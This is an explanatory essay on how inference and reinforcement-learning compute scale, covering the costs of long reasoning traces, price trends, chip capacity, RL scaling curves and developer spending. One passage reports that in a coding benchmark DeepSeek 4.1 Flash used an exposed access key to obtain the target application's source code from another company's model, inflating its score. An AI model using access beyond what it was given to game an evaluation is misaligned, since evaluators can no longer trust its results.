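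The team used five models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, which DeepSeek had made by distillation, training smaller models on R1's outputs. The models had to add n numbers, decide whether n brackets were properly nested, say whether a string of n binary digits contained an even or odd number of ones, and find the item at a given position in a list of n. The sizes ran from 2 to 500, with 100 problems for each size and task. The chance of a correct answer fell roughly exponentially with size:

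p(n) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞) · e^(−n/ν)

p₀ is the chance of success on the smallest problems and p∞ the level at which it bottoms out, for example by guessing. The constant ν measures how large a problem the model can handle. On addition, it was about 26 for the smallest model and 364 for the largest. If each number in the sum carries a fixed risk of a mistake, that risk is about 3.7% for the smallest model and 0.3% for the largest.

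Bigger models did better, but with diminishing returns. On addition, ν grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.69 (95% credible interval 0.53 to 0.85), so doubling the parameters multiplied ν by about 1.6. The exponents for the other three tasks were also between 0 and 1.

Traces grew with the problems too, though less than in proportion on the list task, where doubling the list made correct answers 43% to 48% longer. Surprisingly, larger models were no more concise. On that task, output length scaled with model size to the power −0.03 (interval −0.32 to 0.25), so it hardly changed. A 70-billion-parameter model does about 47 times as much arithmetic per token as one with 1.5 billion, so when both can solve a problem, the larger one uses roughly 47 times as much compute. Laber and colleagues suggest that larger models may be no more concise partly because training rewards correct answers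 and not short ones. They tested a single family of older models on artificial problems, and newer models may well behave differently.

### When more thinking doesn't help

Several studies cited by Laber and colleagues found that accuracy on mathematics and logic problems fell as reasoning traces got longer, or rose and then fell. Researchers call it overthinking when a model reasons past the best length, and underthinking when it stops too early. Inverse scaling means that performance gets worse as compute increases.

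Models write more and fail more on harder problems, so a link between long traces and wrong answers does not by itself show that longer thinking causes errors. In experiments by Laber's team, problem size accounts for both the longer traces and the failures. A fair comparison gives a model the same question with different amounts of thinking.

Longer thinking can lower accuracy if the model keeps reconsidering answers that were already right. Suppose it starts out right 80% of the time. Each time it reconsiders, it has a 10% chance of abandoning a right answer and a 20% chance of correcting a wrong one. After one round its accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76%, and after many rounds it approaches 0.2/(0.1 + 0.2) = 67%. Accuracy falls even though the model is twice as likely to correct a wrong answer as to abandon a right one, because it starts with four times as many right answers as wrong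 ones. Perhaps more often, the extra thinking is wasted, like the 760 tokens that Datta and colleagues' models wrote after settling on their answer.

A test on practical programming shows how much the effect of longer thinking depends on the model. In *Agents on Rails*, Kryukov, Petrov and Baygeldin (2026) gave AI agents 20 requests for new features in Fizzy, a web application built with the Ruby on Rails framework. Each model attempted every request three times at its default effort setting, for 60 runs, and then repeated them at its highest setting. The last column shows each total bill divided by the number of solved runs.

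| Model | Solved, default → highest | Total cost | Cost per solved run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 35% → 53% | $150 → $398 | $7 → $12 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 32% → 32% | $548 → $1,146 | $29 → $60 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 25% → 32% | $591 → $902 | $39 → $47 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 18% → 28% | $45 → $221 | $4 → $13 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 0% → 27% | $1.69 → $29 | none solved → $2 |
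| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 28% → 23% | $175 → $191 | $10 → $14 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 10% → 20% | $158 → $782 | $26 → $65 |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 15% → 17% | $254 → $395 | $28 → $40 |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash (DeepSeek) | 12% → 17% | $23 → $33 | $3 → $3 |

The total cost rose from about $2,250 to about $4,100, and runs took about twice as long. For every model except GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, the additional spending produced fewer solved runs per dollar than spending at the default setting. GPT-6 Astra's 11 additional solved runs cost $248, or about $23 each, compared with $7 each at the default setting.

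Gemini's drop is probably due to chance. It amounts to three runs out of 60, and with so few runs a score near 30% has a standard error of about six points. Gemini's higher setting also added only 3% to its reasoning tokens per step, while OpenAI's models increased theirs by roughly three to eight times, Claude Opus by about 60% and Grok by 25%. Because "maximum effort" adds such different amounts of thinking for each model, a comparison across companies reflects their settings as much as the value of thinking.

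Fable is a better example of longer thinking that didn't help. Its typical run went from 23 minutes to 45, yet it solved 19 runs both times and failed the same requests on the same checks. GPT-5.6 Luna did improve with more effort. At its default effort, it took 19 steps, guessed and never succeeded. At maximum effort, it took 90 steps and ran the test suite five times as often, so part of its gain presumably came from checking its work, not just from longer reasoning.

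One model also used the extra effort to cheat. In its first test at the highest effort setting, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash used an exposed access key in 22 of 60 runs to ask another company's search model for Fizzy's source code. It also succeeded in 22 runs, which would have ranked it second, but 14 of those were runs in which it had used the key. After Kryukov and colleagues closed this loophole, it succeeded in ten.

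### A lasting burden or a falling price?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that the move to reasoning changes the economics of AI, because a developer can spread the cost of training over all its customers but not the cost of inference. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, an essay of his, offers a rule of thumb for comparing the two, counted in factors of ten:

effective scale-up = pre-training scale-up + 0.7 × inference scale-up

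By this rule, 100 times more inference is worth about 25 (10^1.4) times more pre-training. Suppose pre-training costs T and serving the model over its lifetime would cost S without extra thinking. More thinking brings the total to T + 100S, and more pre-training brings it to 25T + S. These are equal when S is about 0.24T. Above that level of use, the extra training is cheaper. A bigger model also costs more to run, but even at five times the cost per answer, the break-even point rises only to about 0.25T.

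Developers don't have to use 100 times more thinking on every question, though. Ord warns against relying too much on such formulas, because the benefit of inference depends on the task and developers can adjust how much they use.

He also thinks the problem comes with the training method. Reinforcement learning, in his account, pays off mainly by letting models make good use of longer outputs, so collecting its gains requires paying for those outputs. (He adds that reinforcement learning itself gives much poorer returns on compute than inference does.)

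Epoch AI replied in February 2026. It accepted that harder tasks often need more steps, which must be paid for each time, but disputed that the cost stays high. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell by a factor of three rather than nine over those eight months. Epoch AI's very rough estimate was that costs generally fall by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first completes it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after.

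The cost falls partly because smaller models learn to match older large ones, often by distillation, and partly because engineers find cheaper ways to run them. Models can also learn to reason more briefly, as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet did between versions 3.7 and 4. Epoch AI says the decline may slow, because below some size a model probably can't be a good general agent, however it was trained. Distilled models also seem to be more brittle and to do disproportionately well on benchmarks, which would make the price of a benchmark score fall faster than the price of useful work.

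The two sides are partly discussing different costs. Epoch AI tracks the cost of achieving a fixed result, whereas Ord focuses mostly on the newest models doing the hardest tasks they can. That same month, *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026) summarized another of Ord's essays as finding that the dollar cost of agents' tasks may be growing even faster than the length of the tasks. A company that always wants the best available answer could face rising costs even as last year's best answer becomes almost free.

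Whether rising costs are a burden also depends on what the answers are worth. In the discussion, Ben West pointed to OpenAI's argument that the value of its models grows exponentially along with their cost. OpenAI had published graphs in which its compute and revenue both tripled each year. Ord doubted that the growth in compute caused the growth in revenue, and thought it more likely that growing revenue let OpenAI afford more compute. He expected inference scaling to run into limits on what people could pay.

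### What later prices show

Newer data supports Epoch AI on the cost of reaching a fixed result. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the cheapest model that reached a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games, and found that the price fell about 47% per quarter, or by a factor of 13 per year. A score of 75% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents per question with a model OpenAI released at the end of January 2025, and 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later.

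The price falls fastest right after a model first reaches a score, at 66% per quarter, and the decline slows to 32% per quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up, so some of the early fall may reflect shrinking profit margins rather than lower production costs. Better hardware explains only a small part of the decline. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. Other causes account for the remaining factor of almost nine.

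An economist's price index is much less encouraging. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. When he followed the same models over time, as statistical agencies do for software, prices fell about 10% a year. Adjusted for model quality, prices roughly halved each year. But the cost per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models increased the number of tokens per task faster than the price per token fell.

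These results differ partly because they measure different things. Roodman and Bye's 13-fold decline applies to a buyer who accepts a fixed level of performance and always switches to the cheapest model that provides it. Zhu's quality-adjusted index tracks posted prices per token across a whole market, and his figure per task includes the extra tokens that reasoning models use. His index is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out benchmarks with signs that models may have seen the questions in training hardly changed the ranking of models, but it moved the index by 0.49 log points a year, against a total of 0.73.

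On balance, the evidence suggests that the cost of inference won't be a lasting burden for any particular task. But it doesn't show that total spending on inference will fall, and it doesn't rule out Ord's concern about the newest and hardest tasks.

### Are there enough chips?

People also ask for more answers when answers get cheaper. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to produce tokens, at a fixed model size and length of text, was growing about 3.4 times a year. The number of tokens that Google and other providers processed was growing about tenfold a year. If both trends held, the ratio of demand to supply would roughly triple every year. The comparison is rough because nobody outside the companies knows how large their models are, and a shift to smaller models would let the same chips produce more tokens. Epoch AI expected a shortage to raise the price of the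 best models and push everyday users towards cheaper ones.

By November, capacity for agents looked better. Epoch AI's Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimated that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Running an agent depends heavily on how fast chips can read their memory and communicate with one another, so his index includes those speeds as well as arithmetic. Newer chips have improved more on this index than on arithmetic alone. The 4.6-fold growth is still well below the tenfold growth in tokens.

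Li and Bye (2026) calculated in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the chips produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the most capable models of October 2026, or billions using cheaper ones. Such estimates depend partly on how long each agent thinks. If every agent wrote ten times as much for each task, the same chips would complete about a tenth as many tasks.

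### Building models or serving them

Selling access to a language model has resembled selling software, with a large upfront cost and a small cost for each additional customer, which favors a few big firms. Ord argued that if the next hundredfold increase in compute goes into answering questions instead of pre-training, this advantage shrinks and smaller firms may have more room. He also described the opposite possibility, in which developers use most of their compute internally, having reasoning models write traces to train the next models.

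In the same Epoch AI essay that predicted teams of agents, Barnett guessed that developers of reasoning models would spend roughly similar amounts on training and inference, though he called this speculative. He based the guess on how developers could already trade one against the other before reasoning models appeared. For instance, they could train a smaller model on more data, which costs more at first but makes every answer cheaper. His colleague Ege Erdil had concluded that, across several such methods, a developer should spend roughly similar amounts on each side.

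If performance is a·log T + b·log I, where T is spending on training and I is spending on inference, the best split of a fixed budget is the one where moving a dollar from one to the other gains nothing. That happens when a/T = b/I, so T/I = a/b. Under Ord's rule of thumb, a is 1 and b is 0.7, which puts 59% of the budget into training and 41% into inference.

Ord's later view is close to Barnett's. In the discussion with Tremlett, he said that it is mathematically best to divide compute according to how much each use improves capability per doubling, perhaps 3:1:2 between pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference. Two thirds would then go to building models. But he expects the share of pre-training to decline as high-quality text runs out. This is the crux of his disagreement with Barnett, because the balance lasts only as long as more compute for either building or running models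 keeps improving capability. If more pre-training stopped helping, the best split would move towards inference.

Spending figures don't yet show which way the balance between serving customers and doing research is shifting. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's computing bill at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, against $433 million for the whole of 2023, but that total doesn't separate customers' questions from research. It also reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month. That use is inference compute, but OpenAI is using it to build models.

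## What more reinforcement learning compute buys and how far it can grow

A developer can also use more compute for the reinforcement learning that produces a reasoning model, by training for more steps, having the model attempt each problem more times or allowing longer reasoning traces. Researchers can now describe fairly well how a single training run improves as its compute grows. It is much less clear what a company gains from a thousand or a million times more compute, because most of the public evidence is a few charts from OpenAI.

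### An S-shaped curve

The most detailed measurements come from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. The team, working mostly at Meta, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one graphics processor). In most experiments it trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a collection of 53,000 mathematics problems, after setting aside 1,000 of them for testing. Every 100 steps, the model attempted each test problem 16 times. The share of correct attempts, or pass rate, followed an S-shaped curve:

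R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the compute spent so far, and R(C) is the pass rate at that point. R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling that the run approaches but never passes. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B is the steepness of the curve.

Suppose a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60% and a steepness of 2. At half of C_mid, it has made a fifth of its possible 40-point gain and reaches 28%. It reaches 40% at C_mid, 52% at twice C_mid and about 58% at four times C_mid. Another doubling adds less than two points. With a steepness of 1, the model would need four times C_mid to reach 52%.

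A lower midpoint or a steeper curve gets the model to its ceiling sooner, but only a higher ceiling improves its final performance. A short experiment can hide this difference, because a method that climbs quickly towards a low ceiling may be ahead after 2,000 GPU-hours and behind after 20,000.

Pre-training researchers usually fit a power law rather than an S-curve. The two have almost the same shape at high compute, but the power law poorly predicted where these runs would level off. Fitted to the first half of the longest run, from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, it gave a ceiling of 100%. When the team left out more of the early data, it gave 74%. The S-curve gave 64.5% both times, and the run levelled off near 65%.

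That run lasted 100,000 GPU-hours, about as many as R1-Zero took on older chips, and its second half closely followed the curve fitted to the first. The team also trained Llama 4 Scout, a larger model that uses only part of its parameters for each token, and a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours of that run matched the results up to 45,000. Three runs with identical settings had ceilings that varied by at most 1.5 points either way, so the team treats differences of less than two points as noise.

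These predictions are good, but each one extends the early part of a run by only a factor of two or three. This helps a developer decide whether to continue a run or which of two methods to choose. It doesn't show that anyone can predict a run a thousand times larger. The formula also assumes that the model and the training problems stay the same, and developers change both.

### What moves the ceiling

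The team fitted the curve again and again while changing one part of the training at a time.

| Change | Effect on the ceiling | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | Much higher | Passes the small model's result with a sixth of its compute |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Higher | Slower at first |
| More problems in each update | Higher | Slower at first |
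| More precise arithmetic in the last layer | Rises from 52% to 61% | Little reported change |
| A different clipping rule | Much higher | Faster |
| Updating the model while answers are still being written | About the same | Much faster |
| A different way of scaling the advantages | About the same | About the same |

Numerical precision matters because the training objective uses a probability ratio, ρ, that compares the current model with the version that wrote the answer. One program writes the answers and another updates the model, and they round numbers slightly differently. These tiny differences distort the ratio, and training is very sensitive to it. Computing the model's last layer with 32-bit numbers in both programs largely removes the mismatch.

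The clipping rule applies to the same ratio. With GRPO, the model stops learning from a token once its ratio passes the limit. CISPO, which the Chinese company MiniMax introduced, only caps the token's weight, so the model still learns from it.

The team combined its best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then removed them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours each. This time most ceilings stayed within the two-point margin, and the runs differed mainly in speed. The choices evidently overlap, since several fix the same instability, so their individual gains can't simply be added together. Some still matter for other models. Precise arithmetic made little difference to the small model once the rest of the recipe was in place, but it helped Scout.

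Longer answers and larger batches slow early progress but raise the performance that training can eventually reach. A laboratory that chose its methods by comparing results after a day of training would therefore tend to reject them.

### How to divide a training budget

Knowing the curve doesn't tell a developer how to spend a given budget. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, studied this question with about 120,000 GPU-hours of experiments on three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. They counted compute as the number of answers the model writes during training:

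C = B_p × n × M

B_p is the number of problems in each update, n the number of attempts at each problem and M the number of updates. A budget of about a million answers allows 4,096 updates of 32 problems with 8 attempts at each, or 64 updates of 32 problems with 512 attempts at each.

With a small budget, few attempts and many updates worked best. The best number of attempts rose with the budget and then levelled off. On problems that the starting model solved 30% to 60% of the time, with 32 problems per update, that number levelled off at about 512. The team tried up to 2,048 attempts without further gains.

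On easy problems, more training attempts mostly made the model more consistent, raising the share of problems it solved four times out of four. On hard problems, they raised the share it solved at least once in four tries, because a larger group of training attempts is more likely to include a rare success.

The best number of attempts per problem was lower on the hard set. Many of those problems stayed unsolved however often the model tried, so the extra attempts produced no signal. Making more updates on the problems the model had begun to solve worked better.

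Making more attempts per problem worked better than making more updates, although theory predicts the opposite for a model learning a single problem. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to interference, in which an update that helps with one problem makes the model worse at another. Even on the easy set, some problems ended training with a pass rate near zero. More attempts per problem spread the improvement more evenly.

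The number of problems per update mattered less than the number of attempts. On the easy set, changing the number of problems moved the final score by 1.9%, while changing the number of attempts moved it by 9.2%. On the hard set, the two effects were similar, at 2.2% and 3.1%. The practical advice is to choose the number of attempts to suit the compute budget, use the fewest problems per update that keep training stable, and use the remaining compute for more updates.

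Khatri and colleagues had found that using fewer problems with more attempts at each, or the reverse, made almost no difference. But they tested only 8 to 32 attempts per problem, so they could easily have missed a larger effect. R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers during training, with 16 attempts per problem. The newer results suggest that this was too few attempts for such a budget, although the best number depends on the model's size and the problems, and DeepSeek's model was far larger and its problems were different.

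The amount of training data also sets a limit. With 6,000 problems, performance kept improving up to 512 attempts, but with 500 problems it peaked at 256, and going to 512 made the model overfit and do worse on new problems.

### Ord's estimate of 10,000 to 100

All of these experiments used small models and budgets that were modest compared with what frontier developers can spend. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), Toby Ord tried to infer the longer trend from OpenAI's published charts. He estimated that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute.

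In OpenAI's charts of o1's accuracy on AIME, 100 times more training compute raised accuracy from about 33% to about 66%, while 100 times more inference compute raised it from about 20% to about 80%.

On a straight-line reading, training adds 33 points over two tenfold increases, or 16.5 for each, against 30 for inference. To gain 60 points from training therefore takes

60 / 16.5 ≈ 3.6 tenfold increases, or about 4,000 times more compute.

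Ord rounds the training slope to half of the inference slope, so going from 20% to 80% takes four tenfold increases in training compute, or 10,000 times more. A logistic curve gives the same figure without the rounding. On this curve, each hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by a constant. A hundredfold increase in training compute raised the odds from about 1:2 to 2:1, a factor of 4. Going from 20% to 80% raises the odds by a factor of 16, or 4 × 4, so it takes two hundredfold increases, which is again 10,000 times more compute.

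Ord checked this against a later chart, from OpenAI's launch of o3 in April 2025, in which accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% as training compute grew 10,000-fold. A straight line through those points implies that rising from 20% to 80% takes about 7,000 times as much compute, and a logistic curve implies about 4,500 times. The two charts support a figure between 4,000 and 10,000, with Ord's at the top of the range.

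The estimate depends heavily on how one reads the charts, because the slope is in the exponent. If training had taken o1 from 30% to 70% instead of from 33% to 66%, the logistic curve would give about 1,900 and the straight line 1,000.

Ord also compared finished models. OpenAI trained o3 with ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o3 needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same score. Ten times as much training therefore had about the same effect as using three times as many tokens, which fits the same ratio. GPT-5 in turn needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on tests of programming and science. That would fit the pattern if GPT-5 had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o3, but he inferred that number from the pattern, so it can't confirm it.

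Ord then estimates how much more reinforcement learning compute would match the gain from one GPT generation to the next. Each jump from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pre-training compute. Two earlier studies suggest that matching such a jump takes about 1,000 times more inference compute, which on Ord's ratio equals 1,000,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. Errors in these estimates multiply when they are combined. The logistic reading of the o3 chart would give about 300,000 times instead, but no company could afford that either.

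### Why the early gains were cheap

Reinforcement learning could grow so fast at first because it used such a small share of training compute. If it uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, multiplying it by ten raises total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training amount, an increase of 9%. The next tenfold increase takes the total from 1.1 to 2, an increase of 82%. The one after that takes it from 2 to 11, which is 5.5 times as much. From then on, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning requires a nearly tenfold increase in total training compute.

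Ord estimated that developers had already scaled up reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling what they spent on training. Another millionfold increase would multiply total training spending by about a million. In the October 2025 version of *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord expected a further tenfold increase to bring perhaps one more jump in reasoning beyond GPT-5, followed by "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". A month later, he wrote that a tenfold or hundredfold increase might bring "another jump or two".

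The arithmetic about cost holds whatever the exact slope. It limits how much a company can gain by buying more compute for the same kind of training. Progress from better methods, problems or chips wouldn't contradict it.

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Ord had suggested a reason for the poor returns. He estimated that a model learns 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour from reinforcement learning than from pre-training. In pre-training, the model gets feedback on how good its prediction of each token was. In reinforcement learning, it may write 10,000 tokens and then learn only whether the answer was right, which is at most one bit of information.

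This can explain why reinforcement learning takes so much compute, but not by itself why its line is flatter. A constant disadvantage would shift the line to the right without changing its slope. Growing traces could flatten it. If traces lengthen in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times more compute allows only ten times more steps. A score that rose with the logarithm of the steps would then have half the slope, plotted against the logarithm of compute, that it would have if traces stayed the same length. Ord found half the slope, although how much traces actually grew at OpenAI is unknown.

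### How much of the gain comes from longer traces?

The 10,000-to-100 figure compares two ways to use more compute. A reasoning model's advantage can also be split between what it learned and the extra tokens it writes. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord split the gain of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, in this way, assuming that Anthropic had built it on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

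Using data from Epoch AI, he plotted the reasoning model's scores against the number of tokens it wrote and drew a line through them. He then measured how far the older model's score fell below that line at its much shorter output length. That gap is how much training improved the score for the same amount of writing. The rest of the gain comes from writing longer traces.

| Benchmark | Gain at the same length | Gain from longer traces | Share from longer traces |
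|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier estimated a roughly even split between training and inference. They compared the older model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the latter's thinking off, and credited the difference to training. But they noted that even with thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers were about twice as long as the older model's. Ord counts that extra length as inference.

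His split is a good measure of what customers pay for, since most of the improvement on the hardest MATH problems required traces up to 30 times as long. The split explains causes less well, because the 28 points from longer traces also depend on the training that made them useful. The analysis also covers only one model, and the older model scored so low on the mock AIME that a straight line may exaggerate the share.

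### Objections to the estimate

Epoch AI replied in February 2026, in the same article that disputed how long high inference costs would last. Epoch accepted that extra inference often seems the more efficient way to improve results on tasks a model can already solve with enough thinking. But it urged caution about the figure of 10,000, because Ord had read the slopes from few data points on charts without numbers on the compute axis.

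The missing numbers are the weaker complaint, because Ord's November version includes a labelled copy of the o1 chart that confirms both axes cover a factor of 100. The remaining problems are that there are few points and that all of the training curves come from one company and one mathematics contest.

Better methods may matter more. Epoch AI pointed out that in Khatri and colleagues' comparison, ScaleRL's curve climbed more than twice as steeply as GRPO's. If OpenAI doubled the slope of its training line, the rise from 20% to 80% would take 100 times as much compute, instead of Ord's figure of 10,000 times. Khatri and colleagues used far less compute than OpenAI, so their comparison shows only that the slope depends heavily on the method. OpenAI had little reason to economize on reinforcement learning while it was a small part of the budget.

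The S-shaped law raises a further doubt about what the charts measure. In the 100,000-hour run, with a steepness of 1.7, going from 26% to 88% of the possible gain takes about six times more compute. On OpenAI's chart, going from 26% to 88% accuracy took 10,000 times more. Accuracy and share of possible gain are different scales, but the gap is enormous. OpenAI's training curve may have been much less steep, or OpenAI may have kept raising the ceiling with new problems and methods, in which case the chart doesn't isolate the effect of compute.

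The comparison between training and inference also doesn't work for tasks that the older model can't do, however long it thinks. Epoch AI says that more reinforcement learning has made some of these tasks possible, including many of the long software tasks that the evaluator METR uses.

Ord seems right that, when an early OpenAI model could already do a task, improving its accuracy through training took much more additional compute than improving it through thinking. His estimate of how much more could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, and no public evidence shows whether it held for the models of 2026.

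### What developers have spent

In May 2025, Epoch AI collected the public information available on compute for reasoning training. Its researcher Ege Erdil had estimated that DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, generated about 2 trillion tokens and cost about $1 million, or about 20% of the cost of pre-training.

DeepSeek's later disclosures suggest a lower number. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, R1 took about 80 hours on 512 processors, on top of R1-Zero's 198, which makes 142,000 GPU-hours in all. For Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI assumed 10¹⁵ operations per second, of which training achieves 30%. On the same assumptions, DeepSeek's total comes to

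142,000 × 3,600 × 0.3 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP,

a quarter of Erdil's estimate. Khatri and colleagues' comparison agrees with the lower figure, since they put R1-Zero alone at 3.75% of pre-training compute.

Nvidia reported 140,000 GPU-hours for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which Epoch AI converted to around 10²³ FLOP. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used far less. It had 90 updates, each using 64 problems with 8 attempts per problem, so it would have written about 460 million tokens if an attempt averaged 10,000 tokens. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, which gives about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for this 14-billion-parameter model.

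Both models had first learned from the traces of other reasoning models, Nvidia's from R1 and Microsoft's from OpenAI's o3-mini. Their small totals are therefore weak evidence of how much it takes to build a model that advances the frontier. But they do show that a good benchmark score isn't enough to infer how much compute went into reinforcement learning.

Later disclosures mostly give ratios. xAI said it used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, according to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. DeepSeek disclosed in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) that its budget for all training after pre-training exceeded 10% of the pre-training cost. The AI coding company Cursor said that reinforcement learning for its model Composer 1.5 used more compute than the base model's pre-training, according to *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a Digital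 Applied company blog post.

| Model | Released | Compute for reinforcement learning | Compared with pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 6 × 10²³ FLOP (Epoch AI); 1.5 × 10²³ from GPU-hours | 20%; about 5% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | 2025 | About 10²³ FLOP | Under 1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | 2025 | Under 10²⁰ FLOP | Under 0.01% |
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | Ten times o1 | Undisclosed |
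| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | Ten times Grok 3 | About equal, from xAI's chart |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Probably over 3 × 10²³ FLOP, with other post-training | Over 10% |
| Composer 1.5 (Cursor) | 2026 | 20 times the earlier version | Over 100% |

The FLOP figure for DeepSeek-V3.2 assumes that DeepSeek measured its 10% against the original pre-training of DeepSeek-V3, which used about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens.

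Newer training methods make the totals harder to count. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek pre-trained its larger model on 33 trillion tokens with 49 billion parameters active at a time, which took about 10²⁵ FLOP. It then used reinforcement learning to train separate specialists in mathematics, programming and other fields, and distilled more than ten of them into one model. This distillation replaced the mixed round of reinforcement learning that ended V3.2's training. A fair total would include every specialist and the distillation, but DeepSeek's description of this training doesn't give one.

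### When would reinforcement learning catch up?

In the same May 2025 article, Epoch AI forecast that this rapid growth couldn't last. OpenAI had released o3 four months after o1, using ten times as much compute to train its reasoning. If that pace continued, reasoning training would soon be as large as the largest training runs of any kind. It could then grow only as fast as those runs, about fourfold a year.

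Suppose reasoning training starts at R = 6 × 10²³ FLOP and the overall frontier at F = 10²⁶. Growth of ten times every four months means three tenfold increases a year. Growth of four times a year is 0.6 of a tenfold increase. The time until they meet is

t = log₁₀(F/R) / (3 − 0.6) = 2.22 / 2.4 ≈ 0.93 years,

or about eleven months. By then both would stand at about 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The result doesn't depend much on the starting point. It becomes 14 months with the lower figure for R1, and six months if o3 had already used 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The pace matters about as much. A tenfold increase every three months gives a result of eight months, and one every five months gives 15. Epoch AI concluded that the two would probably meet by 2026.

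At xAI, reinforcement learning compute caught up with pre-training compute even sooner, according to the company's own chart. The chart, shown at the Grok 4 launch in July 2025, put the two at about the same amount. Quantum Zeitgeist's *xAI Launches Grok 4 to Enhance Reasoning and Multimodal Understanding* repeats xAI's account that it ran reinforcement learning at pre-training scale on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, after improvements that made its training six times more efficient.

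Other developers moved at different speeds. In November 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to using as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. DeepSeek's figure a month later was over 10% of its pre-training compute. Composer 1.5 used more compute for post-training than for pre-training, but it is a specialized coding model built on a fixed base, which makes it a poor guide to the largest general models. Digital Applied overstates the case in concluding that post-training now exceeds pre-training "at frontier labs".

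The forecast was therefore right that reinforcement learning would soon stop being a small addition to training compute, and at least one frontier developer reached that point within months. We don't know whether OpenAI, Google and Anthropic followed on schedule, because none of the absolute figures above come from them. A tenfold increase every four months can't have continued for long. If reinforcement learning had started with as much compute as the rest of training, that growth would have multiplied a company's total training compute by about 500 within a year.

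### Problems, experiments and time

More compute helps only if there are suitable problems to train on. A fixed set of problems can improve a model only so far, and Cheng and colleagues' models began to overfit when the set was small. Khatri and colleagues made several passes through their problems and permanently dropped any that the model already solved at least 90% of the time, since it had little left to learn from them. The supply of useful problems therefore shrinks as the model improves.

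Developers have responded by making more environments, which are simulated settings, such as code repositories, where a model can act with tools and a program or another model can judge the result. DeepSeek generated more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts for V3.2, whereas R1's training had relied mainly on about 51,000 problems in mathematics and programming. Epoch AI cites a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Epoch AI also warns that without varied, high-quality tasks, much of any additional compute could be wasted.

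Developers can evidently buy more training problems, so the supply of problems is probably more an added expense that grows with spending on compute than a fixed limit. How well this works is less certain outside mathematics and programming, where a reliable way to check answers is harder to build than the problems themselves.

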